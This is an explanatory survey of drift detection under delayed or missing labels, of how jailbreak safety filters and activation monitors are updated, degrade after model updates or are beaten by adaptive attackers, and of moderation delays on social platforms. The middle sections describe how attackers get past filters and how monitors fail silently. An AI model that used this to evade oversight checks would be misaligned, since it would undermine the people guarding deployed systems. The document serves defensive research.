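Prati and de Faria track the accuracy on each class separately, which removed the excess alarms. But a detector for missed frauds then gets data only from actual frauds. The researchers set their detector to give a false alarm in 5% of runs, then reduced the share of positive cases that the model identified by 20 percentage points. The detector flagged the change in 19% of runs when there were about 25 positive cases after it, and in 85% when there were about 250. Dangerous cases are usually rare, so the 100 labelled cases a day in the example above may include only one or two of them.

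The formula is also less reliable on real data, because it assumes independent observations. Prati and de Faria calibrated their detectors on shuffled records of electricity prices and airline delays. When they ran the detectors on the same records in the original order, they got false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs. Recalibrating on data in the original order stopped the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost every planted fault, because the records drift constantly on their own and the faults no longer stood out. This may be more realistic for a deployed system, and it suggests that 446 cases is optimistic whenever the background is unstable.

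### Waiting for the truth

All of these detectors need labels, so the wait for labels adds to the time they take to detect a change. Banks take weeks to confirm that a disputed card payment was fraud, and borrowers who default do so months after the loan is granted. A diagnosis may have to wait for laboratory results.

The figures for software defects are better. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam, 2023) cites earlier work by Cabral, Minku and colleagues, who found that developers discovered defects between one day and more than 11 years after the change that caused them. The median was typically close to 90 days or below. Nobody confirms that code is free of defects, so researchers label it as clean if none have been found after a fixed period. Cabral and colleagues consider 90 days a good compromise between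 correct labels and up-to-date ones. But in a project where the median is 90 days, half of the changes eventually found to be defective would first be labelled as clean.

With a 90-day label delay, it would take about 94.5 days to notice that the error rate in the example had doubled. Collecting ten times as many labels would shorten that by only four days.

Gomes and colleagues sort data streams by whether labels arrive immediately or late, and by whether every case eventually gets one. They treat a case that never gets a label as having an infinite delay. Most of the research they survey on partly labelled streams assumes that any labels arrive immediately. Streams with both late and missing labels, which fit fraud and lending fairly well, have been studied much less.

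Experiments with late labels have mostly given similar results. Parreira and Prati (2026) compared seven lengths of delay on eleven datasets. Prati and de Faria report that predictive performance fell as the delay grew. The theory in the previous section predicts this, but the result doesn't show how much of the harm comes from training on old data and how much comes from noticing changes late.

*Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Android apps were fed, in the order they first appeared, to two versions of the same malware classifier, one with the drift detector ADWIN and one with no detector. Each app's label followed a set number of days later. With no delay, the detector greatly improved results. With a one-day delay, the version without a detector did better overall, and the precision of the ADWIN version (the share of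 its malware verdicts that were right) was half what it had been with no delay.

The likely reason is that, after the alarm, the program replaces the old classifier with one trained only on recent labelled apps. If labels are late, those apps are already out of date, and they cover a narrower range than the old classifier's training data. Ceschin and colleagues observe that the new classifier then misses more malware.

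One classifier and one detector tested on one collection of apps are too little evidence to conclude that detectors are useless when labels come late. An operator could also use the alarm to start an investigation instead of an automatic replacement. Still, a one-day delay is short for this field. Ceschin and colleagues cite a study in which antivirus programs took about 19 days to detect the majority of new threats, and they put the delays in malware research at ten days to more than two years.

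*Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer, 2022) examines learning when labels are both late and scarce. The learner could request labels for only a limited share of cases, as when a factory expert inspects some of the parts. The researchers used artificial and real data streams, and in most of them created drift by gradually corrupting the most informative inputs from the halfway point. On an artificial stream of 4,000 cases, the drift detector ADWIN did well only if the expert labelled more than a quarter of the cases and the label delay stayed below 200 cases. Otherwise it missed the drift or reported it after the model had recovered through ordinary retraining.

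### When the system's own decisions hide its mistakes

Some labels never arrive because the system's own decisions prevent them from being collected. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. When a filter blocks a harmless message, its operators seldom find out that the message was harmless.

Suppose that 100 applicants would default if given loans, and the lender's model flags 80 of them for refusal. Its recall, the share of bad loans that it catches, is 80%. The lender approves the other 20, and all of them default. To check its refusals, it also grants loans to a random tenth of the flagged applicants, which reveals 8 of the 80. The lender would calculate a recall of 8/28, or 29%, from its own records. This is far below the true figure because the records leave out the 72 applicants who were correctly refused and never received a loan.

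Prati and de Faria measured this bias in three settings, each with a 10% audit of flagged cases. In simulated loan applications, the recall computed from the available labels was 0.43 too low on average. It was about 0.42 too low in a set of 284,807 card payments, and 0.24 to 0.27 too low in 148,517 network traffic records, some of them attacks. The labels in the last two sets are real, but the researchers simulated which ones the system would see. They also ran the loan simulation with no labels missing and a delay of only about 25 cases. The error in recall was then under 0.01, so selection accounted for nearly all of the bias in that simulation. A delay that was long compared with the detector's memory would have mattered more.

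This bias changes with the model's decisions, which can mislead a change detector. A constant bias would do little harm, because the detector responds only to changes. Without any audit, the recorded recall is zero however good the model is, because every bad loan in the records is one that the model missed. Faults that lead to more refusals are worse, because good applicants whom the model turns away never appear in the records as errors. Such a fault could continue indefinitely.

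An audit fixes this slowly. Suppose the share of refusals that are mistaken rises from 5% to 10%. The operator needs the same 446 labelled cases as before, but if it audits 10% of refusals, it must wait for about 4,460 refusals to get them. At 100 refusals a day, that takes about 45 days instead of 4.5, plus the time until the audited borrowers repay or default.

The simplest way to correct the recorded figures is to count each audited refusal ten times, since it stands for ten. In Prati and de Faria's tests, this left a bias of only 0.03 in the loan simulation and at most 0.005 on the card and network data. But the estimates vary a lot because a few audited cases carry so much weight. In the loan simulation their standard deviation was 0.14, so a detector could easily miss a moderate change. The method also requires the operator to know the exact probability of an audit, which is easy in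 a simulation but harder when customers' complaints decide which cases are reviewed.

Prati and de Faria's own method replaces each missing label with the model's estimated probability that the case is fraudulent, after adjusting those probabilities to match the labels that have arrived. The resulting estimates are much steadier, and in the loan simulation the bias in recall shrank to 0.01. On the card data, that bias was also 0.01 without a delay but grew to 0.14 with one. On the network data, estimated recall was correct, but estimated precision was still 0.09 too low.

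The adjustment is essential. In one run on the card data without it, the model's estimated F1 score, which combines recall and precision on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.95 when the true value was 0.01. The estimate had in effect scored the model against its own predictions. Even with the adjustment, if labels take longer to arrive than the evaluation window lasts, the estimate is based entirely on the model's own probabilities and would not reflect a change in the right answers until the delayed labels arrived.

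### Detectors that need no labels

Some detectors use no labels and monitor the inputs instead. A common measure is the Hellinger distance, which compares how often each value of an input occurs now with how often it occurred in the training data. The distance is close to zero if nothing has changed. If a feature took two values equally often in training and now splits 80 to 20, the distance is 0.32. Other detectors measure how confident the model is, or how well a second model trained on the old inputs can reconstruct the new ones.

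These signals are available at once, even when labels are delayed. In the experiments of Castellani and colleagues, a detector based on the Hellinger distance found the drifts promptly, regardless of how late or how few the labels were. But the researchers had created most of those drifts by corrupting the inputs, and the detector measures changes in the inputs. The experiments therefore show that label-free detection works for covariate shift, but they hardly test whether it works for concept drift.

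Detectors that don't use labels can't, in general, detect pure concept drift, in which the correct labels change but the distribution of inputs stays the same. Such a detector uses only the inputs, or the outputs of an unchanged model, which depend only on the inputs, so it raises alarms exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed. More data or better statistical methods don't help. Automated monitors for toxic content have the same weakness when people change their minds about what counts as toxic.

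How much this matters depends on how often the right answers change while the inputs stay the same. That may be uncommon, since fraudsters who change their method usually leave different traces in the payment data, and a new strain of an illness may bring different patients to the clinic. Xu and Klabjan therefore treat a shift in the inputs as an early sign of possible concept drift. Their system combines six signals by vote to decide whether to retrain, and they report that it beat the other detectors they tried by a wide margin. Only two of the signals, the recent error rate and a measure of how strongly new labelled cases would change the model, use labels, so both arrive late. A change confined to the right answers would move only those two.

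Early signs of change also cause unnecessary alarms. A shop's customers change their habits every December, for instance, but its model may already handle their December habits correctly. An operator who retrained the model after every shift in its inputs would often do so needlessly.

A label-free alarm is better used to decide when to request labels. Castellani and colleagues requested labels at four times the normal rate after each alarm, then at half the normal rate until the total evened out. Over 1,000 cases, this meant about 143 cases at the high rate and 857 at the low one. Accuracy improved considerably without increasing the total number of labels. When the right answers change but the inputs don't, this kind of alarm doesn't go off, so the operator has to keep labelling a random sample even when there is no alarm. Detecting the change then takes the full label delay plus the time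 needed to collect a few hundred cases.

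## Experiments on safety filters that are updated as threats change

After an alarm, someone still has to build a fix. Researchers have measured how well such fixes work mainly on the filters that protect chatbots against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a language model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are public and dated, so researchers can replay them in order and test how well a filter would have worked if its developer had updated it weekly, monthly or never.

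### Why the filter is separate from the model

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) says this training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A filter, which labels each message as harmful or harmless, is usually a much smaller model, so its developer can retrain it far more often. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Sangfor needs about six hours to train a new version of its filter. It adds that a model that relies only on its own training has no other defence once someone gets round that training. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with separate filters of this kind, which block dangerous uses in cybersecurity.

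Filters also add computing costs and can block harmless messages. An earlier generation of Anthropic's filters added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents a cheaper successor. Harmless messages vastly outnumber attacks, so even a low false-alarm rate affects many people. At a million harmless messages a day, a 0.1% rate means 1,000 are wrongly blocked. Researchers therefore usually compare how many attacks different filters miss at the same false-alarm rate.

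### Ten months of attacks, replayed in order

Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The harmless requests come from real conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreak attempts come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked them by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. On average, half of the draws favoured the jailbreaks with the most votes and half favoured those gaining votes fastest. All of these jailbreaks are reusable texts that someone can combine with any harmful request.

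The researchers first trained a filter on one month of data and left it unchanged. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of attacks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period, it missed about 4%.

The researchers then retrained the filter every week. Having people label each week's messages would be ideal but far too expensive on a real service, so they used self-labelling. Only the first month of messages had human labels. Each week after that, the current filter labelled the new messages, and the researchers trained the next version on everything collected so far, treating the filter's labels as correct. This cut the misses from 4% to 0.3%, the same as weekly retraining with human labels on every message. Retraining monthly instead of weekly gave the same result in the last month of data.

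The retraining interval mattered more when the filter had a poor start. In another test, the first human labels covered one week instead of one month. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the filters then missed these shares of attacks:

| Retraining | With human labels | With the filter's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Every month | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Every two months | 0.4% | 4.5% |
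| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |

A filter retrained on correct labels could wait two months between updates with almost no loss in performance. A filter retrained on its own labels every two months did no better than one that was never retrained. At a looser false-alarm rate of 1%, self-labelling did worse than no retraining, whatever the interval between updates. The researchers ran each comparison only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but label quality clearly mattered more here than how often the filter was updated.

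That may be because the drift in these data was slow. The fixed filter's miss rate rose by only about 0.6 percentage points a month. The researchers built the 3,000 simulated attacks from just 76 jailbreaks, which may have contributed to this. Each jailbreak appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful request each time, so most of the attacks reuse a jailbreak text that the filter has already processed.

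### Why self-labelling fails on a new threat

Self-labelling works when attacks change gradually. A slightly altered jailbreak still resembles the old ones, so the filter labels it correctly, though with less confidence, and the next round of training restores that confidence. If an attack is wholly new, the filter labels it harmless, and training the next version on that label reinforces the mistake.

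Piet and colleagues tested their filter on two families of computer-generated attacks that were not in its training data. It caught only 14% of the successful attacks in one family and 10% in the other. About nine in ten of all the attack messages, including the unsuccessful ones, would have entered the next training set with the wrong label.

Trying to save money can cause a similar problem. When the researchers retrained only on the half of each week's messages that the filter was least sure about, misses at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly worse than with no retraining. The filter learns most from these messages when their labels are right, but it is also most likely to label them wrongly.

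The experiment also assumes that the right label for a given message never changes, so it tests covariate shift, not concept drift. If a company banned a topic that it used to allow, self-labelling would keep applying the old rule until someone supplied new labels.

Piet and colleagues built a second system to detect new attacks by examining how a message affects a model. The system takes a message that has already drawn a harmful answer, replaces the harmful request with each of ten others, and sends the resulting messages to a test model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak. It caught 79% and 51% of the successful attacks in the two new families, while the filter caught 14% and 10%.

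This system is less accurate on familiar attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of those that produced harmful answers, compared with 0.2% for the self-labelling filter. It also works only after the model has given a harmful answer, so it can speed up detection of a new attack but can't prevent the first success. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could then add examples to the filter's training data.

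### Patching from a single example

Analysts may have very few examples to add. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *RAPID RESPONSE*, studied how much a developer can do with just one example. They pointed out that people had publicly broken even the best fixed defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers look out for new jailbreaks and block each whole type soon after it appears, instead of trying to build a perfect defence. They built a test called RapidResponseBench to measure how well this works.

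The test used six types of attack on three language models behind the same filter. For each type, the defender got one successful example. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it with other harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the filter on these imitations and on harmless messages. They then adjusted the filter so that it refused about as many messages as before. The updated filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same type more than 240-fold, and that of variants that differed from the example, such as by encoding the text differently, more than 15-fold.

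The imitations accounted for much of the gain. After retraining, the average attack success rate was 12% without them and about 1.3% with 1,000 per attack type. The researchers also had a language model write text-matching rules, which reduced the success rate of attacks of the same type more than 15-fold but worked much less well on variants.

These results cover only building a fix. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards, and their test doesn't count the time this takes. They say that in real use, developers would have to find new jailbreaks before malicious users exploit them. This is easier if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and report them, perhaps for a reward. Developers would also need to test and release updates quickly, using a method that can handle the attacks people actually invent.

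Their remaining condition is a low-stakes setting. Whether it holds depends partly on whether an attacker needs a long series of answers or only a few, and on whether people usually try a jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model swear, before they use it for something dangerous. The researchers note that developers have less influence over this condition than over the others.

### Updating filters in production

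Companies have since used similar methods. When Anthropic strengthened its protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse in May 2025, it expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to improve its defences rapidly. Its report on these safeguards lists rapid response as one of six measures, along with a reward programme for people who find weaknesses.

Ming and colleagues report that 15 new threats got past Sangfor's live filter between April and June 2026. Some were new jailbreaks, and others were topics the filter had never covered, such as help with gambling. A largely automatic system updated the filter to block 14 of them. For each threat, staff take about two hours to confirm it and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then take five hours to write about 4,000 training messages and three hours to check them, and training takes another six. The total is 16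 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a second stage of training. Staff used to need 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand.

Before release, the new filter must reach an F1 score of at least 0.95 on the new threat and lose no more than 0.05 on any earlier one. Each version starts from the same base model and trains on all the data kept so far, so Sangfor can discard a bad update completely. The system failed to close only one threat, an attack in a language that the data-writing models handle poorly.

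The number of threats Sangfor can handle may matter more than the hours it saves on each. Fifteen threats in two months is seven or eight a month, and its staff could deal with only three or four by hand. With manual work alone, the backlog would have grown by about four threats a month, and each new threat would have waited longer than the last.

These are the company's own figures, and they leave out two parts of the correction latency, the time before anyone notices a threat and the review before release. Threats on a new topic can take a long time to notice because the messages look ordinary, and Sangfor learns of most such gaps in its filter from customers.

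*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a filter that retrains itself on messages it flags as unfamiliar. In the paper's own tests, it kept improving against new jailbreaks, while filters without updates stayed at the same level. Ming and colleagues tested it on six of Sangfor's threats. On two of the three new topics, it flagged nothing as unfamiliar, so it never retrained. Sangfor's system automatically searches for messages that are far in meaning from the training data, but it alerts staff only after finding a cluster of at least 30. A person confirms every threat before retraining starts, partly to stop attackers from planting false examples in the training data.

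### Harm that overall measures miss

A developer who updates a filter only after an alarm also has to choose what to measure. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a filter for toxic comments on older posts and tested it on posts from 2017. They measured overall drift with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which here compares how often short sequences of characters occur in two sets of text. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two sets share no sequences. The distance was 0.0775, far below the alarm level of 0.30.

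Meanwhile, the share of comments that attacked people for their identity had risen by 3.25 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic but got past the filter had risen by 1.23 points. Both rises were well above the 0.5-point alarm level. A change like this affects a small part of the text, so it hardly changes a measure that averages over all of it.

But the researchers chose the alarm levels themselves, and a lower level for overall drift would have caught this change. It might also have set off an alarm every time people started discussing something new. Measuring missed comments requires labels, which the researchers already had but a live service would have to wait for.

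Xin and colleagues then retrained the filter on 800 examples, many of them chosen because the old version was likely to get them wrong. The new version caught 87.8% of toxic comments, up from 84.5%. The published figures imply that false alarms stayed at about 21% of harmless comments, so the filter had become better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. On a second dataset, of hate speech written to be hard to detect, the share caught rose from 71.1% to 85.2%, but the figures imply that false alarms also rose, from about 63% to 71% of harmless comments. Part of that gain therefore came from flagging more comments of every kind.

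The paper also concludes that choosing difficult examples works better than taking a random sample with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, but its figures for the random sample don't fit with those for the other methods. They imply that a third of the comments in the first test were toxic, whereas the others imply half. This makes the comparison too unreliable to show which way of choosing examples is better.

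### When a model update breaks the filter

Some filters check a message using the numbers that the language model computes internally while processing it, rather than the text itself. This takes little extra computation because the model produces those numbers anyway. But the filter may stop working when the model is updated, because the same message then produces different numbers.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN'T BELIEVE IT'S NOT ROBUST*, simulated such changes by adding random noise to the numbers. Before the change, the filter gave a toxic comment a higher score than a harmless one about 85% of the time. Afterwards it did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. But its average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 80%. An operator who tracked only the filter's confidence could easily have missed the failure.

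The paper describes this as the effect of a tiny change, a rotation of each list of numbers by about 1°. But its formula adds noise separately to each of the 896 numbers in a list, and together these changes rotate the list by about 31°. The experiment shows that such a filter can fail without an obvious warning, but not that small updates to real models cause this.

Some real model updates weaken safety filters far more often than others. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested unchanged filters on two models after 12 kinds of update. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run reduced the filter's ability to rank harmful messages above harmless ones by five points or more in only 1.9% of tests. Further training reduced it by that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the training method.

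Duan also tested a repair that needs no new labels. The developer runs the same messages through the old and new models and fits a formula that converts the new numbers into approximations of the old ones. The unchanged filter then runs on the converted numbers. This worked in all 111 cases that needed a repair, although the filter only had to regain half of what it had lost to count as repaired.

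A filter acts only when a score passes a threshold, so an update that pushes all the scores up or down together can change what the filter flags even if it still ranks messages well. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran 18 tests on public updates of language models, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests, and in the worst one it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another test it fell by more than half, and the share of harmful messages caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. The ranking barely changed in any of the tests, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of the failures.

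Nine of these eleven failures involved raw models that had not learned to follow instructions, which companies seldom offer to the public as chatbots. The other two occurred in the eight tests that went from one instruction-following version to another, which is still a high failure rate for a company that updates its model often. Resetting the threshold with stored harmless messages restored the false-alarm rate without new labels, but the store needs protection because contaminating 1% of it left the filter almost useless.

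A filter that depends on a model's internal numbers therefore loses some of the advantage of being separate from the model. After each correction to the model, the developer must either delay the release to check the filter or run a filter that may no longer work.

### Opponents who respond to each fix

Replayed attacks come in a fixed order, whatever the filter does. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the filter or don't try to get round it. The votes on JailbreakChat reflect what worked against the chatbots of 2023. If those chatbots had used the weekly filter, people would probably have abandoned the jailbreaks it blocked and looked for others, so the drift might have been faster. In a live service, the miss rate would probably be higher than 0.3%. Peng and colleagues tested variants of each attack but prepared them in advance. They warn that attackers who know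 how the patching works may design attacks around it.

Another weakness of public test data is that a filter's developers may have trained it on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten ready-made filters and found a large drop in performance on new prompts that didn't come from public tests. The paper suggests that such training may partly explain the drop.

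Even a low miss rate offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 73 attempts for a 95% chance of getting past a filter that misses 4% of attacks, and about 1,000 if the filter misses 0.3%. The lower miss rate would greatly slow a person typing each attempt, but a program can make 1,000 attempts quickly if nobody stops it. Attackers can also learn from each refusal, so they may need fewer attempts.

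*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports tests of safety filters against two attack programs that revise their approach after each failure. The filters didn't change during the tests. A filter that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted.

In *FORK* (2026), an attacking program and a filter took turns updating, four times each, and the researchers tested every version of the attacker against every version of the filter on 65 cases. The attackers' average success rate was 51.0% against the original filter, 36.5% after the filter's first update and 32.7% after its second. Two more updates brought no further improvement. After each of the filter's first three updates, the next version of the attacker did better against the updated filter than the previous version had, although twice the difference was about one case.

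The updates cut successful attacks by about a third without making the protected system worse at harmless tasks. But the attack success rate levelled off far above the near-zero rates in the replayed tests. Theory predicts a similar floor for a learner tracking a target that keeps changing. Four rounds on 65 cases are too few to tell whether the plateau would last.

Records from live services could give better evidence, because real attackers do respond. Ming and colleagues show that Sangfor's filter still blocked earlier threats after several updates, but they tested it on messages from when each threat first appeared, so the tests can't show whether the people behind a blocked attack gave up or switched to a new threat. New threats arrived about every four days.

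## Content moderation: how much harm late removal still prevents

AI companies publish few records of how quickly they fix faults. Social media companies have to publish more, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to record every moderation decision in a public database. Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a platform's rules, then removing or restricting them or warning their authors. The records give the dates of the post and the decision, and researchers can separately measure how fast posts spread. This makes moderation the best-measured case of a race between harm and correction. It is also partly a test of deployed AI, because some of the decisions are automated. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) found that TikTok reported 92% of its decisions in the database's first 100 days as fully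 automated.

### How quickly posts spread

Content half-life is the time in which a post draws half of all the direct reactions it will ever draw. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, list estimates for several platforms. Graffius (2026), in *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts*, has since updated them:

| Platform | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
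| X (formerly Twitter) | 24 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 18 hours |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 10.6 days |
| Pinterest | 3.75 months | 4 months |

Graffius relies partly on proprietary commercial data, so the exact figures are hard to check. But the platforms differ so much that, even if the figures are somewhat off, a one-day delay is short on YouTube and very long on X.

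Removing a post after a day can still prevent some harm, and the amount depends heavily on how much of the post's engagement comes late. On Facebook, about 78% of non-viral posts reach 80% of their lifetime engagement within a day, and viral posts take two days, according to the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy. Real posts keep drawing engagement for longer than a constant halving time would imply. If reactions on X kept halving every 52 minutes, only about one in 200 million would come after the first day, and removing the post then would prevent almost no harm.

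### Why late removal helps more against contagious posts

Schneider and Rizoiu treat a harmful post somewhat like a case of infectious disease. On average, it directly produces *n* more harmful posts, such as replies and reshares, and each of those produces *n* more. If *n* is below 1, the chain dies out, and the expected number of harmful posts, including the original, is 1 + *n* + *n*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *n*).

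Now suppose that the platform removes every harmful post in the chain a fixed time after it appears. Each post then has time to produce only *m* direct offspring, and the total falls to 1/(1 − *m*). The harm reduction, or the share of the chain that removal prevents, is

(*n* − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

In the table below, removal comes so late that both kinds of post have already produced 90% of their direct offspring.

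| | More contagious | Less contagious |
|---|---|---|
| Direct offspring without removal (*n*) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Direct offspring before removal (*m*) | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Total posts without removal | 5 | 1.67 |
| Total posts with removal | 3.57 | 1.56 |
| Harm reduction | 29% | 6% |

Late removal does more against the contagious post because each offspring it prevents would have had more descendants. The gap is even wider in absolute terms, since removal prevents about 1.4 posts in the contagious chain and 0.1 in the other, a fourteenfold difference. Schneider and Rizoiu therefore suggest that people who report harmful content should concentrate on posts with *n* above 0.8. To do that, they would need to recognise a contagious post before most of its spread is over.

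The formula also assumes that the platform finds and removes every harmful descendant, with the delay for each counted from when it was posted. If the platform removed only the original post, the reductions in the table would fall to 8% and 4%. Most of the advantage against contagious posts therefore comes from removing the descendants.

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to 479,051 tweets with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst, all from the second half of 2022. A typical #climatescam discussion had an *n* of 0.75 and a half-life of about 7.5 minutes, compared with 0.44 and 14 minutes for the nationalist hashtags. Removal after 24 hours would prevent 29.18% of the harm from #climatescam posts and 13.29% from the nationalist ones. To prevent 20%, a platform could wait more than a day with #climatescam but only 2.2 hours with the nationalist hashtags,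 even though #climatescam posts drew reactions faster.

In the model, removing a #climatescam post after 24 hours, or nearly 200 half-lives, can still prevent harm because reactions fade according to a power law, which falls steeply at first and then very slowly. With the fitted values, about 14% of the direct reactions to a post come after the first day, and about 6% after the first month. If reactions faded exponentially with the same half-life, removal at that point would prevent practically no harm. The 29% reduction in harm therefore depends on an accurate estimate of the tail, where there are few reactions to measure.

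Schneider and Rizoiu also didn't check which posts were harmful. They chose topics that earlier research and news reports had linked to harmful content, and they assumed that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread the same way.

### Stopping a whole topic at once

A platform can also act against a false story as a whole instead of one post at a time. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, studied 454 bursts of misinformation on Twitter around the 2020 US election, totaling about 10 million posts. They fitted a model to each burst in five-minute steps. In the model, the number of new posts in each step depends on the topic's "virality", which rises with the follower counts of the people who have just posted about it and otherwise fades.

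To simulate removal, the researchers let a burst run for a set time and then stopped all posting on the topic. Stopping it within 30 minutes cut the total number of posts by 93.8%, and stopping it after four hours cut the total by 55.6%. The researchers call it generous to assume that a platform could notice the story, check the facts, decide what to do and find all the posts in that time. If the platform managed this for only a random fifth of the bursts, the 30-minute response would prevent about 19% of posts on average.

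Repairing a faulty AI model is more like stopping a topic than removing single posts, because a working repair prevents all later instances of the fault. Deleting a model's bad outputs one by one is closer to the process Schneider and Rizoiu describe.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also tested a milder measure called a virality circuit breaker, in which the platform leaves the posts up but stops promoting them. A 10% cut in virality after four hours reduced the number of posts by 45.3%, nearly as much as removal at the same point. Such a cut is much stronger than showing a topic to 10% fewer people, because the number of posts in the model grows exponentially with virality. If virality multiplies the posting rate by *e*⁵, or about 148, then a 10% cut lowers the factor to *e*⁴·⁵, or about 90. This results in 39% fewer posts in one step, which lowers virality in the next.

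The researchers then combined several measures at levels they considered realistic. Circuit breakers took effect after two hours on only 5% of content, and the platform later removed a fifth of that content. Prompts to think about accuracy reduced sharing by 10%, and the platform banned some repeat offenders. Together, these measures cut the total by 53.3%. The prompts alone would have cut it by 26.4%, and they don't depend on a fast response because they're already in place when a false story appears.

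No platform has run an experiment to check these figures. The model also covers only the bursts, although a quarter of the posts about a typical story came after its largest burst. Larger bursts led to more discussion afterwards, so the researchers expect similar reductions in that later discussion.

### How long platforms take

*Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines how long posts stay online, using all the 2024 records in which five platforms gave illegality as the reason for their decision. These made up about 515,000 of 1.6 billion records, or 0.03%, because platforms usually cite their own rules even when a post is also illegal.

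The researchers estimated the average delay between posting and removal by fitting a curve that assumes the same chance of removal every day. The curve fits the quick removals fairly well and the slow ones badly. They therefore also fitted it in a way that gives more weight to the slow removals, with very different results:

| Platform | Records | Average delay | Average delay, slow removals weighted more |
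|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 93,358 | 6 days | 1,762 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 30 days | 563 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 491 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 519 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 1,134 days |

Truong and colleagues suggest that an old post has few viewers left to report it, so its chance of removal drops. The averages in the third column are therefore probably too low, and TikTok's average covers only its faster removals.

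YouTube's figure mostly reflects copyright cases. A rights holder may complain about a video that has been online for years, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly YouTube removes a call to violence. The estimated delay on YouTube ranged from 12 to 2,362 days, depending on the type of illegal content.

Some platforms look much faster when decisions of all kinds are counted. Trujillo and colleagues analysed all 353 million records that eight platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023. TikTok acted on the day of posting in 89% of cases, and Facebook acted within a week in 72%. YouTube took more than 30 days in 70.7%. TikTok is probably this fast because its software catches huge numbers of ordinary violations immediately. The study by Truong and colleagues includes more posts that got past the software.

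The dates aren't always reliable. X reported that it made every decision on the day of posting and without any automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider very implausible, and Truong and colleagues left X out. The field for the date of the content can also hold the date when someone opened an account. If a platform bans a three-year-old account for something it posted yesterday, the record may show a delay of three years. Posts that nobody ever found have no record, which makes delays look shorter than they are.

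*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion moderation records from the eight months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024 and found no significant change in platforms' reported enforcement. Several platforms had described special election measures in their risk reports, so either those measures changed little or the records are too coarse to show their effect.

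### Why three models disagree about a one-day delay

Truong and colleagues tested different removal delays in a simulated network of about 10,000 accounts, based on real Twitter data. At each step, accounts post something new or repost something from their feeds, and they are more likely to repost posts that are appealing, popular and recent. An illegal post disappears from every feed when the platform removes it.

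If removal took less than about nine hours on average, it prevented 95% to 100% of the spread. With an average delay of one day, removal cut both the number of people who saw illegal content and the number of times they saw it by about 60%. Beyond about 46 days, it made almost no difference to how much illegal content was in circulation. The average delays for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, shown in the third column of the table, are all longer than that.

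The 60% is at least twice what Schneider and Rizoiu found for 24 hours. Bak-Coleman and colleagues had already reached 55.6% at four hours, so their model would give a lower figure for a full day. The three models represent removal differently:

| Model | What removal does | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Rizoiu | Deletes harmful posts one at a time | When each post appears |
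| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Stops all posts on a topic | When the burst begins |
| Truong and colleagues | Deletes a post from every feed | When the post appears, with a random delay |

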